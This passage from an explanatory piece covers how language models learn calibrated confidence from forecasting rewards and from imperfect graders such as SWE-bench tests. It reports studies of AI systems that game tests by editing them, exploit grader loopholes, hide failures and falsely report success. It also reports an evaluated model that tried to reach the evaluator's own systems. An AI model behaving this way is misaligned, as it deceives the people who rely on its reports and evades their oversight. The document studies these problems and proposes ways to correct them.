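The right target also depends on when the model states its confidence. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to give one probability before reasoning and another after answering. Before reasoning, the model can judge only how hard the question is, so they scored the first probability against the model's success rate over many attempts and the second against the grade of the particular answer. On math problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had roughly half the calibration error it had with the best single-confidence method, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best.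 It also had the lowest calibration error on trivia and graduate-level science questions, which it hadn't trained on.

### Forecasting questions with late outcomes

Models can also train by forecasting real events, such as elections. The reward can then be the Brier penalty alone, because the model can't make its forecast come true. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model this way. A response with no usable probability received the maximum penalty of 1 in one version of the training and 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%, in another.

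Outcomes are usually clear, but they can take months to arrive. A model has an advantage over a person here because its developers can store every forecast and score it later. The wait still slows training, and the model may change so much in the meantime that its old forecasts are less useful for training it. In Ma and colleagues' math experiments, training the model's confidence on attempts the current version hadn't written raised calibration error from 13 points to 22.

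The most common way around the delay is to use past events and hide from the model everything published after the forecast date. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B this way. Its Brier score improved by 27%, its calibration error halved, and it forecast better than a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a project that made tens of thousands of forecasting questions from news reports.

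Hiding the outcome from the model during training is difficult. *AlphaBet* proves that this kind of training favors honest forecasts, assuming that no information about the outcome leaks through. If a search returns an article updated after the election, the model can earn the highest reward by finding the result and stating 100%. It will then appear to forecast very well in training without having learned anything about predicting the next election. In Hogarth's terms, the learning setting contains information that the target setting lacks.

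Live questions avoid this problem. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system in which models forecast unresolved events and get their rewards once the outcomes are known. Over eight days of training, forecasts on a fixed set of 500 questions generally improved. Developers who don't want to wait for outcomes can reward a model for matching the current price in a prediction market. The survey describes this as trading variance for bias, since market prices are less erratic than single outcomes but can be wrong.

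Even with past events, each question provides only one outcome. Thirty-two attempts at a math problem can include both right and wrong answers, but 32 forecasts of an election are all scored against the same result. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that early projects improved Brier scores by 5% to 10%. It suggests stopping training early because prolonged training could push forecasts toward 0% or 100%.

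One cause of extreme forecasts is a step in a popular training algorithm, GRPO. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and a model makes two forecasts, 60% and 80%. The Brier penalty for the 80% forecast is 0.12 lower than for the 60% forecast if the event happens, and 0.28 higher if it doesn't. These differences cancel out on average (0.7 × 0.12 = 0.3 × 0.28), as they should, because both forecasts are ten percentage points off.

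But GRPO divides the differences in reward within each group of attempts by their spread. With two forecasts, this makes all wins and losses the same size. The higher forecast wins 70% of the time, so training keeps pushing the model toward 100%. The German finance professionals made a related mistake when they adjusted their ranges as much after a hit as after a miss. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained with GRPO to predict chance events were highly overconfident, while models trained with two algorithms that don't divide by the spread were well calibrated. Damani and colleagues left the division out of their training.

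## When training outcomes mislead a model about its own work

Every method of training calibrated confidence relies on a grader, which may be a set of tests, a program or another model. When a math problem has a known answer, graders rarely accept a wrong one. But developers also train agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to work through a task in many steps. An agent's work is harder to check, and scoring a model's confidence against wrong grades can teach it to misjudge its own work.

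### Learning to predict the tests

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 60 work. All 60 pass the tests, but so do 20 of the 40 broken ones, so 80 programs pass. If developers score the model's confidence against these results with a proper scoring rule, the model scores best by stating 80% confidence. It will then be perfectly calibrated about passing the tests but 20 percentage points overconfident that its programs work.

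A calibration curve based on the test results would show no error, and more training would only keep the model closer to 80%. The model's record is accurate but doesn't measure what people want to know, as with the interviewer whose firm trained every new employee.

The error is larger on harder problems. With the same tests, if 90% of a model's programs work, 95% will pass, but if 20% work, 60% will pass. The model will be overconfident by 5 percentage points on the easy problems and by 40 on the hard ones.

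Training can also widen the gap, because the model learns to write programs that pass. If only 60 programs in 100 still work, but nine in ten of the broken ones eventually pass, the pass rate and the model's confidence will both be 96%.

### How often graders are wrong

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a patch, which is a change to the code, and the patch passes if it succeeds on tests from the project. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that 7.8% of passing patches were wrong when researchers ran all of the project's tests instead of the usual selection. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests, which rejected about 20% of passing patches from 30 leading agents (2,184 of 11,041). The invented example, in which 25% of the passing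 programs are broken, is therefore not far-fetched.

Weak tests often miss cases that their authors didn't think of. One problem required code that converts a password to text. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

Human reviewers are stricter still. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of these projects review 296 AI-written patches. METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests. The estimate adjusts for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches their projects had already adopted. They rejected some AI patches for poor style, so the estimate doesn't mean that half were broken.

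Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because they are too weak.

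The company Datacurve checked the tests for 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and found that they accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. The rates for Datacurve's own benchmark were 0.3% and 1.1%, though the company was judging its own product and used a language model to decide which solutions were correct.

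If a is the share of broken programs that pass, b the share of working programs that fail, and w the share that work, the pass rate is

w(1 − b) + (1 − w)a

The table shows the confidence a model would learn to state under the lenient tests of the invented example and under tests with the error rates Datacurve found.

| Programs that work | Confidence learned from lenient tests | Confidence learned from tests like SWE-Bench Pro's |
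|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 69% |
| 60% | 80% | 49% |
| 20% | 60% | 22% |

A faulty grader can therefore make a model underconfident too, and strict tests do this mostly on easy problems.

Carefully built tests do much better. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reviewed 216 patches that had passed tests from programming contests and found only four wrong. Language models make worse graders. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites one in which a model grading math answers accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. A simple rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones. Some model graders have approved an answer consisting of a single colon.

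### Random errors and loopholes

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error usually affects training more than the error rate does. Random errors mostly slow learning. In the invented example, a working program always scores 1 and a broken one scores 0.5 on average. The gap is half what it should be, but it still favors working programs, and comparing each attempt with others at the same problem cancels out the undeserved points.

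Random grading errors don't cancel out when the reward scores stated confidence, because the target is then the pass rate itself. Errors that a model can tolerate while learning to program will still teach it to state 80% confidence instead of 60%. The studies in the survey measured mainly how grading errors affect answer quality, so they probably understate the harm to self-assessment.

Grading errors that a model can learn to trigger are worse for both. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the grader accepted wrong answers to arithmetic problems if they contained the word "python". The model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound grader. *Gaia2* (2026) reports an accidental case in which an agent in training learned to fill its output with increasingly complex code, which led the model grading it to accept wrong results. Adding a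 style check stopped this.

A model can learn to use a loophole only if it sometimes stumbles on the loophole and the grader then rewards it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measured both factors before training and could predict from them which loophole a model would exploit first.

Some finished models look for such loopholes. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered coding benchmarks so that the tests contradicted the instructions, then told models to follow the instructions. A model could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of altered SWE-bench tasks and 54% of another, but only 2.9% of a set of simpler, single-file problems. These figures are approximate, because some altered tasks were faulty in other ways. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the SWE-bench tasks, dropped 54 of 348 from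 one set and 66 of 348 from the other.

Cheating rates vary widely between models and tests. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), they ranged from 0% for two of Anthropic's Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that attempts to cheat were concentrated on the hardest problems. Lenient tests already inflate confidence most on hard problems, and cheating would add to that error.

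### Tasks that training leaves out

A grader can be accurate on every task it scores and still give a model a misleading record, because developers tend to leave out work that nobody knows how to check automatically. The firm that never hired low scorers had the same problem. A model may learn how often its code passes tests without learning how often that code is easy to maintain, or how often its advice on a vague request is any good. METR's maintainers were checking partly for such qualities, and their verdicts suggest that success on the graded part is a poor guide to the rest. It is hard to say how much this affects confidence in general, because measuring it would require a way to grade the work that was left out.

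Training may also leave out impossible tasks. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 tasks that users bring are impossible, and a model solves 75% of the others. Its true success rate is 60%, but if it trained only on solvable tasks, it will have learned to state 75% confidence.

One common training practice could make this worse. Gupta and Joshi note that some algorithms discard any task on which all attempts receive the same reward, because the model can't learn from it which attempts were better. This removes tasks that the model always fails, which is reasonable when the reward depends only on correctness. But the model can still learn about confidence from these failures, because the Brier penalty is larger for a confident failure than for a doubtful one. Developers who filter tasks by correctness before scoring confidence would lose that feedback.

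Agents behave badly when a task can't be done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Guo and colleagues, who broke tools or removed files that a task required and found that agents would hide the problem and report success. The UK's AI Security Institute once gave a model a cybersecurity task that was accidentally impossible. According to the institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems.

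These cases don't show that a lack of impossible tasks in training was the cause. Models may instead have trained on many tasks with contradictory tests and learned to pass by ignoring the instructions. Either kind of training would give a model little reason to report that a task can't be done.

### Long tasks and unfamiliar work

Long tasks produce few outcomes per hour of work. In the time an agent takes to finish one eight-hour task, it could finish 480 one-minute tasks. Developers can run many copies at once, so they don't have to wait decades for enough cases, as someone who makes one forecast a year would. But each outcome takes a lot of computation and doesn't show which of hundreds of steps went wrong.

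The outcomes of long tasks may also be less reliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's finding that, on tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16% of the runs scored as successes were illegitimate. METR couldn't settle on a score for one OpenAI model because of its cheating. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, estimates of the length of task the model could complete half the time ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

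Agents on long tasks can stay optimistic for hours without checking their results. *ResearchGym* (2026) tests agents on AI research. One agent wrote that its system was in a "strong state" when the system was scoring about 17 points, compared with 3,395 for the method the agent was supposed to improve. The agent made such predictions after changing the code or starting a job, rather than after looking at results.

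Deployed work can also differ from training tasks in what counts as success. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) gave coding agents tasks in business software. The software reported an error when the code was faulty, but usually not when the agent made a poor business decision. The agents almost always reported success. The paper suggests that training on code had taught them to treat a task as finished once the code ran. This explanation fits a mismatch between learning and target settings, but the researchers did not test it by training agents differently.

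Other studies have found the same pattern in other kinds of work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that operate everyday apps and found that they reported success in 75.8% of the tasks they failed. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered websites to make tasks harder. Four of six agents declared at least 99% of these tasks complete but failed between 54% and 85% of them. The other two declared only about 65% complete, but more than half of those were also failures, so their reports weren't much more reliable.

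False reports are often partly true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that changed some code, passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but had sent the result to the wrong place. The test results were accurate for the code, but the tests did not check where the agent sent it.

### What agents expect of themselves

A report of success can't show how well calibrated an agent is, because it doesn't give a probability. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for probabilities in three experiments. In the first, models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying. All were overconfident, though most could tell to some extent which tasks they would solve.

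The second experiment tested whether the models could learn from outcomes. Each model received nine offers of work, which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the researchers chose the tasks so that it would succeed on half. It could see its earlier offers and results throughout. Some models, including several of the Claude Sonnet models, became less confident and turned down more work, which raised their profits. But every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50% at the ninth offer.

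Nine offers are a short trial for detecting overconfidence. By the two-standard-error rule, someone who states 80% confidence but is right half the time needs about 12 cases to notice, and the models saw outcomes only for the work they accepted. They lost money mainly because their estimates were too high, since their choices were roughly sensible given those estimates.

In the third experiment, models worked on SWE-bench Verified problems and gave a new estimate after every step. Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve, but the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

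Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three newer models on 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. A second copy of each model estimated the probability of success, either before the work began or after reviewing the finished patch. The last three columns show how often a successful patch received a higher estimate than a failed one. Random estimates would give 50%.

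| Model | Patches that passed | Average estimate after review | Separation before work | Separation after review | Separation after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 62% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 53% | 51% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 64% | 55% | 64% |

Seeing the patch seems to have made the estimates slightly less informative, perhaps because a plausible patch is reassuring. However, the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

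The pass rates come from the faulty SWE-Bench Pro tests, so some of the "failed" patches may have worked. If those tests accept 8.5% of wrong solutions and reject 24% of correct ones, the true success rates would be about 39%, 20% and 27%, and the models would still be overconfident by more than 30 points.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered overconfidence by up to 15 points. GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its estimates equally for good and bad patches. A statistical correction of its ordinary estimates worked far better, cutting calibration error from 42 points to 1. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad patches than for good ones, though again the difference could be chance.

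Stronger models have appeared since these experiments, and they may estimate their chances better, but false reports are still a problem. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI now check their newer models for exaggerated claims of success.

### Rewarding an honest report

Scoring a model's stated confidence against test results also rewards high confidence when the model detects that it has exploited a test. If its broken program passes, stating 20% receives a Brier penalty of 0.64 and stating 100% receives none, so the scoring penalizes the model for accurately reporting that its program is probably wrong.

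OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove this incentive by rewarding honesty separately. A model first gives its answer and then writes a "confession" that lists the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. Another model grades the confession only for honesty, and that grade does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps any reward it earned by cheating.

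OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behavior. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If it misbehaved in 22% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in one of every five cases of misbehavior.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the method doesn't need a perfect grader for the confessions. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests. Cheating then gets more reward on average. A lie in the confession may also have a 50% chance of fooling the grader, but the model can easily prove that it cheated by showing how. As long as the grader accepts a true confession more than half the time, confessing truthfully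 gets more reward on average than lying.

In an OpenAI experiment that supports the argument, a model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence. A weak model that was bad at counting graded both the text and the confession. The model being trained learned to fool the grader by labeling its sentences with false word counts. Yet its confessions became more accurate during training, until it admitted nearly every failure.

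The argument is weaker when the model reports that nothing is wrong. The grader can check an admission by looking at one fault, but to check a clean report it has to examine all of the work, which it was too weak to do.

Even an honest model also can't report a problem it doesn't know about. If the model in the invented example sincerely believes that every program that passes the tests works, it won't know to report the 20 broken ones. Barak and colleagues found that the model was more likely to fail to confess when it was confused than when it had misbehaved on purpose. When AISI questioned newer models that had tried to cheat, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time, perhaps partly because they had misunderstood the rules.

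### Requirements for better training

These failures suggest five requirements for training a model to judge its own work. Researchers have tried parts of each, mostly when testing models rather than when training their confidence.

| Requirement | Failure it addresses | Tried | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger tests that the model can't see | Broken solutions pass | Catches wrong patches and prevents most cheating | Would bring stated confidence closer to the truth |
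| Expert audits of a random sample | Nobody knows the grader's error rate | Reveals faults in benchmarks, though not always from random samples | Would correct confidence during training |
| Tasks known to be impossible | Agents report success on tasks nobody could do | Exposes cheating in finished models | Would teach models to report that a task can't be done |
| Scored confidence | The reward ignores what the model states | Improves calibration on single answers | Would do the same for long tasks |
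| Tests on unfamiliar tasks | Confidence fits only the training tasks | Reveals large errors on new kinds of question | Would show whether an agent's estimates hold up in deployment |

Hiding the tests reduced cheating in *ImpossibleBench* to nearly zero, but models also solved fewer of the ordinary problems. A compromise is to let the model run some tests while it works and score its confidence against other, hidden tests. The hidden tests need to be stronger than the visible ones, or the model will learn to predict a second set of faulty results.

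Audits need to be random for the same reason that doctors need to X-ray some patients they think are healthy. If a quarter of passing programs are broken, experts would have to check about 300 randomly chosen passing programs to estimate that share to within five percentage points. They should also check some programs that failed, because otherwise they would never discover that the tests are too strict. Occasional checks may not be enough to stop a model from exploiting a loophole. In the "python" experiment, the faulty grader alone would have halted the learning of correct answers. With a reliable grader on every tenth training step, that learning was only delayed, but preventing outright collapse took a reliable grader on every second step.

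Impossible tasks should look like ordinary ones and be about as common in training as in real use. If half of the training tasks were impossible but only one in twenty real tasks was, a model that couldn't tell which were impossible would learn to give up too easily. The model also needs a way to report that a task is impossible. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag a task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

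Scored confidence has hardly been tested on long tasks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that earlier work trained models to judge single answers, and sets out to train agents to predict whether a whole task will succeed. Gupta and Joshi likewise found no studies of how grading errors affect the training of agents on long tasks. Developers who use scored confidence on such tasks will need to keep some kinds of work out of training and have people check the agent's estimates on that work. For instance, an agent trained on code could be asked to manage orders in business software, where a program can run without errors and still buy the wrong goods.
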